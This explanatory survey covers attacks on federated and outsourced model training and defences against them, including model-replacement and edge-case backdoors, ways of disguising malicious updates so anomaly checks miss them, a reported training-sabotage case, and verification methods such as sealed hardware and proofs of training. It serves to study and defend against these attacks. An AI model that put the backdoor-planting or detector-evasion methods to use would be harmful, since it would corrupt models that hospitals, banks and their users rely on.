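*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, August 2026) derives a bound on how differently one adversarial example can affect two clients. The paper studies FedProx, a version of federated learning in which each client uses its own local model, which is penalized during training for moving far from the global model.

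In each round, the attacker $A$ and the victim $V$ start from the same global model. Their models then drift apart because they train on different mixes of labels. Let $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ be the shares of class $c$ in their data, and let

$$D=\sum_c |p_V(c)-p_A(c)|.$$

After $s$ local training steps, the two models' losses on the same adversarial example differ by at most

$$\iota\,\eta\,D\sum_{l=0}^{s-1} b^{\,l}\,G.$$

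Here $\eta$ is the size of a training step, $G$ is the largest gradient, and $\iota$ limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. The factor $b$ measures how much one step can widen an existing gap between the models, and the FedProx penalty reduces $b$. The formula here multiplies $D$ by the sum, as in the proof, although the printed theorem adds them.

If 10% of the loans at one bank went bad and 20% at another, $D$ is $0.1+0.1=0.2$. If half the loans at a third bank went bad, $D$ between it and the first bank is 0.8, and the bound is four times as large. When $D$ is small, an example that does great damage to the attacker's model must also do great damage to the victim's.

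The bound does not protect a bank with unusual customers, because it sets a maximum difference between the losses but no minimum. It also depends only on the mix of labels, and its proof assumes that the examples within each class are alike at every client. Two banks with the same share of bad loans could still have very different models if one lends to farmers and the other to students.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, the gap between the two models' losses did grow with $D$, with rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5. But the difference gave little practical protection. Even when the clients had very uneven mixes of classes, undefended models classified fewer than 1% of the altered images correctly.

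Xiong and colleagues therefore combined adversarial training with a filter that learns to weaken the parts of an image that attacks exploit. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images, one network's accuracy under one attack was 56.7%, compared with 47.5% with adversarial training alone. On the house numbers, another network's accuracy rose only from 27.6% to 29.0%.

### How one client can replace the global model

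An active client can send the server an update that no honest training would produce. The server averages the clients' updates, which reduces each client's effect on the model, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a client can offset this by enlarging its update.

Suppose the attacker wants the next global model to be $X$, which works normally but contains a backdoor. Late in training, the honest updates are small and roughly cancel out. The attacker can then ignore them and submit the local model

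$$\tilde L=G^t+\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G^t).$$

The server multiplies the attacker's update by $\eta/n$, which leaves $X-G^t$, and the global model becomes approximately $X$. For example, if a weight is 5 and the attacker wants it to be 7, then with 100 banks and $\eta=1$ the attacker submits $5+100\cdot 2=205$. The server adds a hundredth of the difference between 205 and 5 to the weight, which becomes 7.

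Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. They wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. One malicious client taking part in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on other images. The success rate then fell gradually as honest clients continued training.

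Unaltered images can trigger this backdoor, because some cars already have racing stripes. A similar backdoor in the loan model could approve everyone who names a certain employer. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants self-driving cars to mistake a particular advertisement for a stop sign. With adversarial examples, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards, but a backdoor would work on them unaltered.

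The attack also needed far fewer malicious clients than data poisoning alone. In a test with about 80,000 Reddit users, the model learned to predict the next word, and the attacker wanted it to complete certain sentences with a chosen word. Eight malicious clients were enough for a 50% success rate. Data poisoning needed at least 400 according to the paper's introduction, but its results section says 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000.

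A server that can see individual updates might notice one that is 100 times too large. The attacker can respond by including the server's test in its own training. It then minimises

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{anomaly}},$$

where the first loss covers both the normal task and the backdoor, and the second measures how unusual the update would look to the server. With secure aggregation the attacker needs no disguise, because the server cannot examine any single update.

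Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied an attacker with the narrower goal of getting one chosen input misclassified. The attacker was one of ten clients training a network to classify pictures of clothing, and it wanted the network to label a particular sandal as a sneaker. It trained on that picture with the false label and multiplied its update by ten. After three rounds the network gave the wrong answer with high confidence, and it still learned to classify other clothing well. The attack also worked on a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, a task much closer to that of a loan model.

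The applicant at $(4,3)$ could not get approved by a small change. With this attack, a bank that helps train the model could have that one application approved unchanged.

Bhagoji and colleagues also considered a server that checks each update's accuracy on test data and its distance from the other updates. These checks detected the simple attack in every round. When the attacker alternated between training for the false answer and training to pass the checks, the attack avoided detection in almost all rounds.

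### Backdoors on rare inputs

A backdoor fades when honest clients have similar examples with correct labels, because their training corrects the error. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) therefore targeted inputs that honest clients rarely have. In one test the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The CIFAR-10 dataset has many aeroplanes but none from Southwest. Across five image and text tasks, the attack worked when 0.5% to 1% of the clients were malicious. It weakened when honest clients also had some of the rare images with correct labels, but still worked fairly well when they had half of them.

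Wang and colleagues also proved a link between adversarial examples and backdoors. In the loan model, a rare applicant at $(4,3)$ might also have \$10,000 of grant income, so that the normally empty third field $x_3$ is 1. This applicant's score is 14. An adversarial change to the application of length 3 in the best direction lowers the score by 15, and the model approves. Changing the third weight from 0 to −15 lowers the score by the same amount without changing the application. The scores of customers without grant income stay the same.

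The theorem does the same inside a network with several fully connected layers. It looks for a change $\Delta$ to one layer's weights that has no effect on the ordinary examples and has the same effect on each rare example as an adversarial change to the input. If adversarial changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ exist for $k$ rare examples, then there is a suitable $\Delta$ with

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt k}{\rho}.$$

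The number $\rho$ is small when some examples produce nearly the same signals in that layer as a combination of others. A small weight change may therefore be enough to put a backdoor in a network that small input changes can fool. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples.

The theorem assumes that no example's signals in the chosen layer are a linear combination of the other examples' signals. This requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, so 50,000 training images would need at least 50,000 units. The theorem also shows only that harmful weights exist, not that a client can steer training towards them. The experiments are better evidence that a client can do this.

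### How many clients an attacker needs

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) objects that research on poisoning federated learning makes unrealistic assumptions, including about the share of clients that the attacker controls. Xiong and colleagues make the same objection, noting that studies of poisoning often let the attacker control 10% to 25% of clients, which for Gboard would mean more than 10 million users. They therefore study evasion, which a single client can carry out.

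*Back to the Drawing Board* is mainly about untargeted poisoning, which is meant to make the model worse at everything. Backdoors need fewer clients, and 0.01% was enough in the Reddit test. In a system with a billion users, that would still be 100,000 phones, and nobody has shown that the percentage stays the same at that scale.

An attacker may also be able to create fake clients instead of taking over existing ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares the two approaches in a system with about 3,400 clients before any fake ones join. It assumes that a fake client costs \$1 and a compromised one \$100. As a defence, the server limits the size of each update.

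| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 179 fake (5% of the total) | $179 | 1.4 |
| 850 fake (20%) | $850 | 7.5 |
| 1,458 fake (30%) | $1,458 | 17.0 |
| 170 compromised (5%) | $17,000 | 3.0 |

An attacker can therefore cheaply gain a large share of the clients in a small system that anyone can join. At the same price per client, a 5% share of a system with a billion honest users would require about 53 million fake clients and cost about \$53 million, and the operator would probably notice so many new accounts.

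The objection is much weaker when the clients are organisations. If ten banks train a model together, one dishonest bank is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round if the server uses them all. Bhagoji and colleagues' test with ten clients fits this case well.

Scale also affects passive clients. A surrogate model trained on the data from one phone among a billion would be useless, since even 1% of the clients' data gave a transfer rate of only about 3% without extra techniques. But if the phone's owner can read the global model, they can attack it without influencing its training, no matter how many other users there are.

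### Why filtering the updates is difficult

The usual defence is robust aggregation, in which the server replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of suspicious updates. For example, it can shorten any update above a certain length, or take the median of each weight. Another rule, Krum, selects the single update closest to the others.

Shortening updates slows an attacker but may not stop it. In the example with one weight, suppose the server cuts every update to a length of at most 20. The attacker can then move the weight by only 0.2 per round, and needs ten rounds to move it from 5 to 7 if the honest clients do not push the weight back.

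If the attacker's update looks ordinary enough for Krum to select it, that update alone determines the next global model, so the attacker does not need to enlarge it. Wang and colleagues found that carefully limited updates got their backdoor past all the defences they tested, including Krum. But attackers who could change only their data usually failed against Krum.

But Krum also rejected updates from honest clients. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, Krum never selected an update from any of them. If only one of the 100 banks lends to farmers, a rule like this may treat its honest updates as an attack, leaving the joint model bad at judging farmers.

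*On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) argues that this is a general problem. It divides most robust aggregation rules into two groups. Distance-based rules compare an update with a reference, such as the average of the other updates. Behaviour-based rules test what the update does, for example by measuring the updated model's errors on test data.

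For distance-based rules, they prove that a participant that could tell every harmful update from every harmless one would already know enough to build a good model alone. It could search through possible updates, keep those it judged harmless, and assemble the model from them. The search might take far too long in practice, but the participant would already have all the information it needed. A participant that still has something to learn from the others must therefore accept updates it cannot fully judge.

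Behaviour-based rules have the same problem. A bank needs test records from farmers to find out whether an update spoils the model's decisions about them. Banks with many such records can test the update well but have little to learn from it, and the banks that would benefit most cannot test it because they have none.

Raynal and Troncoso tested three distance-based rules on handwritten digit recognition with 20 participants, two of them malicious. The attackers tried to replace the model with one whose weights were all zero. When the participants had different mixes of digits, the honest participants learned nothing under any of the rules, while the attackers still made progress. When the mixes were similar, the honest participants learned and the attackers progressed more slowly.

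They then varied the maximum size of an accepted update. With a limit of 0.5, the attackers made little progress in 50 passes through the data, but the honest participants learned nothing. A limit of 5 let the honest participants learn quickly when nobody attacked, but it also let attackers gain almost full control. One rule sets its limit based on how much the participants' updates differ, and the attackers nearly tripled that limit by sending updates designed to increase the differences.

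In a test on diabetes records, with two malicious participants out of ten, the models ended up predicting "no diabetes" for every patient. Their error rate was only 32%, because 68% of the patients in the test data did not have diabetes. This matched the best result in the study that had proposed the system, so the attack seemed to have failed when judged by error rate alone. The same failure could go unnoticed in the loan model if most loans turn out well and the banks check only its average accuracy.

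The proof rules out perfect filtering by distance, but a filter that lets through a little damage may be good enough for some uses. Raynal and Troncoso accept such a filter for advertising, for example, but not for medicine or self-driving cars.

### Staying inside the filter, or voting instead

Attackers can also send updates that a filter only just accepts. In a 2026 attack by Zhao, Shi and colleagues, described in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, malicious clients use the server's last global update to estimate the next honest updates. They choose updates that point in a similar enough direction to pass the filter, but lie as far from the centre as it allows. They then change the direction slightly, and repeat this every round so that the errors add up and make the model worse in general. Zhao and colleagues tested the attack against plain averaging and 12 other aggregation rules, and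 concluded that it remains a serious threat despite recent progress in defences. They allow the attacker to control up to half of the clients, so the objection about unrealistic shares applies here too.

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura et al., 2026) builds on a defence that limits a malicious client's influence without trying to recognise malicious updates. The server divides the clients into separate groups, each group trains its own model, and the models vote on every input. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so it can change only one vote.

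Suppose 11 groups of banks vote on an application, and nine would correctly refuse it if every bank were honest. If three of those nine groups each contain one malicious bank, the vote could become 6 to 5, which is still a refusal. A malicious bank in a fourth group could make it 5 to 6, and the application would be approved. In general, $m$ malicious clients cannot change the result if the right answer leads by more than $2m$ votes. The server can count the test inputs with a lead that large to get a minimum accuracy that holds whatever those $m$ clients do.

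Earlier versions assigned clients to groups at random, so some groups could end up with very one-sided data. Nakada and colleagues have each client train for one pass, use the updates to estimate which clients have similar data, and then spread those clients across groups. In their tests, the method tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping did.

The guarantee never covers more malicious clients than half the number of groups, so 11 groups can withstand at most five. Adding groups would raise this limit, but each model would then learn from fewer clients. Voting therefore suits a consortium of banks better than a phone keyboard with thousands of fake users. The server must also see each client's first update to form the groups, and those updates may reveal some of the inputs.

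CARVY-FL also assumes that the server is honest. Raynal and Troncoso exclude malicious servers from their analysis because clients accept the model that the server sends them, so a malicious server can already change the model arbitrarily.

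## The argument for treating the trainer as a trust boundary

Robust aggregation and voting protect a server from dishonest clients, but the clients must still trust whoever runs the server. Security engineers examine this kind of trust by marking trust boundaries, the lines between parts of a system with different levels of trust. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, requests that cross a boundary often need authentication and permission, and the receiving side may have to check incoming data or block it.

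Suppose ten hospitals want a model that decides which patients get an urgent appointment with a specialist, but none has enough records to train one alone. Nine send their records to the tenth, Hospital A, which trains the model and sends each of the others a copy. A dishonest employee at Hospital A could use this position to sell urgent appointments by telling patients which small detail to change on their forms.

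### Where the idea comes from

Trust boundaries come from threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how someone could abuse a system. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* says the company first documented its method in an internal paper in 1999. Engineers draw a diagram of the system's programs, stored data and outside parties, with arrows for the data that flows between them. They draw trust boundaries as dotted lines between parts that have different privileges, then list what could go wrong at each part.

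The term seems to be slightly younger. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* traces it through Microsoft's early security books. *Writing Secure Code* defines trust boundaries in its second edition (2003) but does not mention them in its first (2002). *Threat Modeling* (2004) draws similar lines but calls them "privilege boundaries". Microsoft's *Trust boundary*, a training page for engineers, gives connections to third-party services as an example, and Hospital A is such a service to the other nine hospitals.

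A trust boundary does not stop anything by itself. The blog quotes Microsoft's distinction between an ordinary trust boundary and a "security boundary", which is a trust boundary that the company has defended robustly for a long time. Drawing a trust boundary around Hospital A shows where checks belong, but adequate checks may not exist yet.

The nine hospitals can draw this line while believing that Hospital A is honest. Microsoft advises designers to examine assumptions such as "cloud computing services are inherently trustworthy" and to ask what would happen if they were false. Here, someone could hack Hospital A's computers, or one employee could act alone. In CalTrain, the sealed-hardware system described earlier, Gu and colleagues similarly assume that some of the parties supplying data may be malicious, some careless, and some honest but hacked.

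### What crosses the line

| Direction | What crosses | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nine hospitals to Hospital A | patient records and labels, later reports of mistakes | Hospital A misuses private data, or a hospital sends false records |
| Hospital A to nine hospitals | weights, the program that runs them, accuracy figures, later updates | the model contains planted errors, or the program contains malicious code |

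Hospital A also keeps things that never cross back, such as copies of the records, intermediate models and the random numbers.

Hospitals already guard the records they send out. Microsoft notes that in some cases health information protected by the US privacy law HIPAA should not cross a trust boundary at all. The returning model needs a different kind of protection, because the danger is tampering rather than disclosure. Microsoft's standard list of threats also includes repudiation, which means denying something one has done. If the model later makes a suspicious mistake, Hospital A could deny having changed anything, and the others could not easily show otherwise without a record of the training run.

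Shostack points out that data that has passed a check is trustworthy only for certain purposes, and the same is true of a model. A virus scan of the delivered program may find known malware, and a test on past patients may show that the model is accurate, but neither would find a well-hidden backdoor.

### How NIST classifies the trainer

The latest edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks (March 2025) classifies attackers by what they control rather than by their role. For models that make predictions, it lists six capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs after deployment. The fifth is the ability to query the model, and the sixth concerns whether the attacker can change the labels.

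Hospital A controls the training data, labels, parameters and source code, while an ordinary outsider can usually only query the model or alter inputs after deployment. NIST's definition of source code control includes the random number generator and any third-party libraries. NIST adds that attackers can use this control to plant backdoors, "particularly when training is outsourced to a more powerful entity".

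This scheme has no separate category for a passive trainer. NIST discusses such a trainer only indirectly, by noting that access to the data, code or parameters can strengthen white-box attacks even if the attacker cannot change any of them.

NIST treats malicious model suppliers as a supply-chain problem. Its example is the Dropout Attack, in which the attacker manipulates the randomness used in training to make the model worse at recognising chosen classes. Many ordinary networks use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so the attack does not depend on the special random layers used in the undetectability proofs. NIST calls designing models that can withstand a malicious supplier "a critical open problem".

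### The argument in five steps

The case for putting a boundary around Hospital A runs as follows:

1. A party that sees the inputs and runs the training can keep the model or build a close surrogate.
2. Its evasion attacks are therefore at least as strong as an outsider's.
3. If it interferes with the training, it can gain control that no outsider has.
4. The recipients cannot always rule this out by examining the model.
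5. The recipients must therefore either trust the trainer or check its work where it enters their systems.

Hospital A sees every record and holds the finished weights, so the argument's first step is true here. But the hospitals could hide the records with encryption, or train inside sealed hardware that hides the weights. Either would make that step false, or at least much weaker.

With such protection, the hospitals would already be treating Hospital A as a trust boundary, because they would be limiting what it could see instead of relying on its honesty. The protection might also achieve less than they expect. Hospital A needs the model for its own patients, so it may get the weights as a user even if it never saw them as a trainer. In CalTrain, every participant receives the finished model with the first layers encrypted under a key that the participant supplied, so each participant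 can decrypt its own copy.

The second step is that the trainer can attack the model at least as well as an outsider can. Hospital A can do almost anything an outsider can, such as sending in a patient with an altered form and watching the result, and its extra knowledge can only help. If the hospitals published the weights, any outsider could compute the same attacks. The trainer would still be no weaker than an outsider, but that would no longer be a reason to single out the trainer.

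This already applies among the ten hospitals, because they all have the weights. Evasion gives them a reason to guard against one another and to check patients' forms, but hardly any reason to worry about Hospital A in particular.

**Gaining extra control.** An active Hospital A could plant a backdoor that only its employee could use, or flip the labels on certain patients' records. A defender of the arrangement might answer that the hospital would be deterred because it would break its contract, lose its partners and perhaps face prosecution.

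Whether this deters anyone depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose an employee would gain $G$ from tampering and lose $P$ if caught, and the chance of being caught is $p$. Tampering then pays, on average, if

$$G > pP.$$

If tampering earns \$100,000 and being caught costs \$1 million, tampering pays when the chance of being caught is below 10%. Bogdanov and colleagues likewise argue that a malicious provider will want to keep tampering undetectable because detection may have consequences for the provider. Contracts therefore deter crude tampering more effectively than well-hidden backdoors.

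The gain and the loss may also fall on different people, since the employee gets the money while the hospital risks its reputation. The employee still risks being caught, because they have to sell the service to patients, any of whom might talk. If the model affects only minor decisions, the gain may be too small to justify that risk.

If the recipients can read the weights, as the other nine hospitals can, the proofs that a backdoor is undetectable cover only certain architectures.

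Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless conclude that whenever an untrusted party has trained a classifier, its users "must" assume the risk of a backdoor. This overstates what has been proved for ordinary networks with visible weights, but it is reasonable advice because nobody has an inspection method that reliably finds every backdoor in them. The hospitals still need evidence that inspection works, and the limits of the proofs are not evidence that it does.

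The hospitals could also avoid the problem by asking for a simpler model. Someone can read a formula with ten weights and ask why the patient's postcode has such a large effect. This makes the fourth step false for some models, though a reviewer could still miss a biased weight that looked medically reasonable. A simpler model may also be less accurate, and the hospitals presumably pooled their records to improve accuracy.

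### Whether the conclusion follows

The hospitals have options besides trusting and checking. Shostack lists four responses to a threat, in order of preference: redesign the system, use standard protections, use custom protections with caution, or accept the risk. The hospitals could redesign the system so the model can move patients up the queue but never down. A patient harmed by flipped labels would then wait no longer than they would without the model, unless other patients were moved ahead of them. The hospitals could also knowingly accept the risk, which is different from believing that Hospital A is honest.

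A more serious gap is that the first two steps do not support checking the returned model, because a passive trainer leaves nothing in it to find. Protection against a passive Hospital A has to come before that check, by limiting what it receives and keeps, or after, by checking the forms that patients submit.

The case for checking Hospital A's work therefore rests on the risk of active tampering. It is strongest when one party trains for many others, the others cannot repeat the training, the model is too complex to read, and someone could profit from its mistakes. All four conditions hold for the ten hospitals. Treating the trainer as a trust boundary would achieve much less if a contractor were training a small, readable model on public data.

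### Other places to draw the line

Most defences against poisoning place the trust boundary at the parties that supply data. The known history of poisoning supports this. In all three kinds of documented case that NIST lists, the attackers submitted data to a system that kept learning after its release. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted slightly different copies of the same ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware.

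In the hospital case, this line would lead Hospital A to check the records that the other nine send. That would protect the model from a dishonest hospital among the nine, but it would not protect the nine from Hospital A, which can change the records after checking them. Privacy also makes the checks harder. Gu and colleagues point out that when participants hide their data from one another, they also hide poisoned examples, and nobody can trace a later mistake to the party that caused it.

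The hospitals could instead draw the trust boundary around the inputs to the finished model. Every altered form has to cross this boundary, whether it exploits a natural weakness or a planted one, so a single check could stop outsiders, passive trainers and active trainers. For example, a nurse could measure the patient's blood pressure again instead of accepting the figure on the form. But many details are hard to verify, and a single unchecked detail is enough to trigger a backdoor. Checking the inputs also doesn't protect honest patients if Hospital A has trained the model to make mistakes on unaltered forms.

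For generative models, which produce text or images, NIST suggests that designers treat the model itself as an untrusted component and limit the damage its outputs can do. The hospitals could apply the same idea by having a doctor review every decision to delay an appointment. That would help regardless of who trained the model, but the reviews would take up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

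CalTrain comes closest to drawing a trust boundary around every party. Its participants trust only the sealed processors, not one another or the company that operates the server. This many boundaries can take a lot of work to secure. Hospital A has nine connections to the other hospitals, but if all ten exchanged updates directly, there would be $10\cdot 9/2=45$ connections to secure. Shostack lists trust boundaries among the main things that complicate a system's diagram.

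In federated learning, drawing a trust boundary around every party is the same as drawing one around every trainer, because each client runs part of the training. The two differ in the hospital case, where nine hospitals only supply data. The hospitals don't have to choose just one boundary, and checking patients' forms would catch attacks that no examination of Hospital A could reveal. But checking the delivered model, or how Hospital A trained it, could find planted errors before the model decides about any patient.

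### Tampering by people with training access

The best-documented recent case involves an employee rather than a company. In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's owner, confirmed that it had fired an intern for allegedly interfering with the training of AI models (Rogelberg, 2024). ByteDance said that the intern had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, and that this had disrupted a research project but no official projects (TechNode, 2024). The company sued for 8 million yuan, about \$1.1 million, which Insurance Journal (2024) described as an unusual sum to seek from an intern.

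A court found a breach of contract and ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the damages sought, according to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). An appeal was still pending in October 2026.

The two sides disagree about what happened. In a podcast that month, the intern admitted using a program written by GPT to stop or stall another intern's training jobs, about five times in ten days. The intern rejected the word "poisoning" and denied touching anyone else's experiments. On the day the podcast appeared, five named people published a much more serious account. They allege that the sabotage began in March 2024, lasted until the end of July and affected two projects. Their allegations include these changes:

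- noise added to the weights of a text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers for another model to use;
- an altered optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights, which moved them in the direction that raised the loss;
- training steps twice the intended size, with logs that still showed normal values;
- data shuffled according to the current time, so that nobody could reproduce a faulty run.

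The accusers also describe a "backdoor", meaning a way to send commands to the computers remotely rather than a hidden property of a model. Another 虎嗅网 article, *双面田柯宇* (2026), stresses that the account is one-sided and that the intern had not publicly answered it.

If the account is accurate, one intern interfered with the weights, the training procedure and the random numbers. Colleagues noticed because training kept failing. Someone planting hidden errors would have tried to keep training running normally, and might have attracted less attention. Even what the intern admits shows that a person with ordinary access to a training system may misuse it over a workplace grievance. A trust boundary around Hospital A would not protect it from its own staff, so the hospital would also need boundaries inside.

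Other recent reports are less directly relevant. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) describes an alleged attempt to make a recording at OpenAI, which led researchers to call for tighter limits on what employees can access. The alleged act was information gathering, which is closer to what a passive trainer does. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and saved models can cause AI coding agents to run an attacker's commands. That threat comes from suppliers of data and models, including trainers.

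No public report describes a provably undetectable backdoor in a deployed model. In 2025 NIST still wrote that such backdoors would pose serious problems "if proven practical". The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has planted one, because examining the model would not reveal it. People would probably discover the backdoor only if someone with the key disclosed it or a user noticed a pattern in the altered inputs.

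## Checks that reduce reliance on the trainer

The bank's easiest check is to scan the finished model. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, a scanner for image classifiers. HTell feeds random numbers into the last part of the network and looks for a class that gets unusually strong responses, because planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the region that belongs to the attacker's class. On more than 6,000 backdoored networks and 700 clean ones, it caught 99.03% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean networks, taking about 13 milliseconds per network.

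If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner with these error rates flags about 22 models in 1,000, and only one of those has a backdoor. The test also covered 21 known types of attack, and a trainer could use another. For example, the cosine backdoor favours no single class, and the proof that it is undetectable applies to scanners like this one. The bank therefore needs checks that do not depend on recognising a backdoor in the weights.

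### Hiding the inputs or the weights

Sealed hardware can restrain both passive and active trainers. It hides data from the operator. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, so an active trainer cannot swap in a different program without the bank noticing.

In 2018, CalTrain used early hardware whose protected area held only 128 MB and could not use graphics chips, so Gu and colleagues sealed only the first layers of the network inside it. To decide how many to seal, they turned each layer's output into images and checked whether a second network could still recognise the original picture. In an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, the outputs of the first three layers still revealed some pictures, so the first four layers had to stay inside. This made training about 8% slower on an ordinary processor, while sealing all ten layers that hold weights made it 22% slower.

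In CalTrain, the later layers ran on unprotected hardware, so the operator could read the signals entering them and could have edited them to plant a backdoor. The operator did not control the random numbers used to rotate and distort the training pictures, because a generator inside the processor supplied them.

CalTrain also kept a fingerprint of every training example and a record of who had supplied it. When a user reported a suspicious answer, the system looked up the training examples that the network represented most like the user's input. Gu and colleagues tried this on a published face-recognition model with a backdoor, and it found the poisoned pictures behind the false matches. It also found ordinary mistakes in the data, where only 49.7% of the pictures labelled as one actor clearly showed him. These records help trace a dishonest data supplier, but only after the model has made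 a mistake.

The newest chips can seal the whole training loop, but the operator still learns roughly how much data there is and how long training takes. The bank must also trust the company that made the chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sealed hardware as fast but dependent on that trust.

Training on encrypted data does not require trust in a chip maker. The operator learns the size of the dataset, the structure of the model and the number of steps, but not the records or the weights. However, the method is slow, as Zhou and colleagues measured, and it does not protect against an active trainer. In schemes that let anyone encrypt, the operator could encrypt false records and mix them with the bank's. To rule that out, the bank would also need evidence that the operator ran the agreed computation.

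### Proving that the training was correct

A zero-knowledge proof of training can provide this evidence. The firm first publishes commitments, short fingerprints that fix the data and the starting weights without revealing them. It then writes every training operation as an equation and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations. If the bank checks that the fingerprint of the data matches its own records, the firm cannot add or relabel records, alter the training code or edit the final weights.

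Much of a network's arithmetic consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the bank verify a sum without adding it up. Suppose the firm claims that $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+4x_2$ adds up to 14 over the four inputs whose entries are all 0 or 1. The check runs as follows:

1. The firm leaves $x_1$ open, adds over $x_2$, and sends $g_1(X)=6X+4$. The bank checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=4+10=14$.
2. The bank picks a random number, say 5, and computes $g_1(5)=34$. The firm sends $g_2(X)=f(5,X)=15+4X$, and the bank checks that $g_2(0)+g_2(1)=15+19=34$.
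3. The bank picks another random number, say 2, and checks that $g_2(2)=23$ equals $f(5,2)$.

A firm that claimed 15 would have to send a wrong line in some round. A wrong line matches the correct one at no more than one point, so checking it at a random number from a large enough range almost always reveals the error. A sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. If $f$ is secret, the firm uses its commitments to prove the single value the bank needs at the end.

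Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because a run is long, often random, and carries its state from step to step. The firm must also account for every intermediate number. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The computation fits on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

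The table shows the reported overhead for four systems. Liang, Guo and colleagues collected the figures for the first two in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), and Xia and colleagues collected those for VeriLoRA. The last row comes from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). The final column assumes that the firm proves 10,000 steps one after another.

| System | Model | Proving time per step | 10,000 steps |
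|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | image network, 10.1 million parameters | 882 s | 102 days |
| ZKAudit | image network, 3.5 million parameters | 328 s | 38 days |
| VeriLoRA | language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters, adapter only | 122–249 s | 14–29 days |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | language model, adapter only | 17–31 s | 2–4 days |

VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. A laptop can check the final proof in Verifiable Fine-Tuning in about 0.2 seconds.

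The number of parameters is a poor predictor of proving time. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites zkDL, a system that needs less than a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters, about the size of Kaizen's. The type of network and the hardware probably explain much of the difference in time between the two systems.

The two language-model systems need relatively little computation because they train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the large original model unchanged. Their proofs do not cover the original model's training. If that model already contained a backdoor, the firm could honestly prove every step of the fine-tuning and still deliver a backdoored model.

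Some proofs cover less and take less time. Xia and colleagues list one that shows only that the trainer limited each record's influence and added the promised privacy noise. This proof would catch the dishonest company that Ge and colleagues worry about. For networks of up to 11.2 million parameters, it takes between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per training example.

Liang and colleagues' method checks the finished model without examining the training run. The trainer commits to the final weights, an auditor then chooses test examples, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on them. Because the weights are fixed before the examples are chosen, the trainer can't fit the model to the test. In their benchmarks, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the proof only measures accuracy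 on the chosen examples, so a model with a backdoor that needs a rare trigger would pass.

### Re-running disputed steps

Proof-of-learning, an older method that needs less computation, dates from 2021. The trainer saves copies of the weights during the run and gives them to a verifier, who repeats some of the training between them. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, explain that the verifier picks the stretches where the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training changes them slowly. A dishonest trainer can therefore avoid detection by spreading its changes over many small steps that the verifier doesn't repeat. The verifier must also tolerate small numerical differences between machines, which leaves more room for tampering. Arun and colleagues report that researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks on the method, and they consider it suitable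 only for low-value work.

In their own system, Verde, the bank gives the same job to two or more trainers. If the trainers return identical models, the bank accepts the result. If the models differ, the bank acts as referee and finds the first point of disagreement. For a run of 10,000 steps, this could work as follows:

1. Each trainer sends fingerprints of 100 saved models, one for every 100 steps. The bank finds the first pair that differs.
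2. The trainers repeat the 100 steps before that point and send a fingerprint for each. The bank now knows the first step on which they disagree.
3. The trainers send fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the bank finds the first operation that differs.
4. If the trainers agree on the operation's inputs but not on its result, the bank recomputes it and rejects the trainer that got it wrong.

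The trainers repeat about 1% of the run. The bank performs a single operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The bank gets the right model if at least one trainer is honest, but if all of them cheat in the same way, there is no dispute and the bank accepts a bad model.
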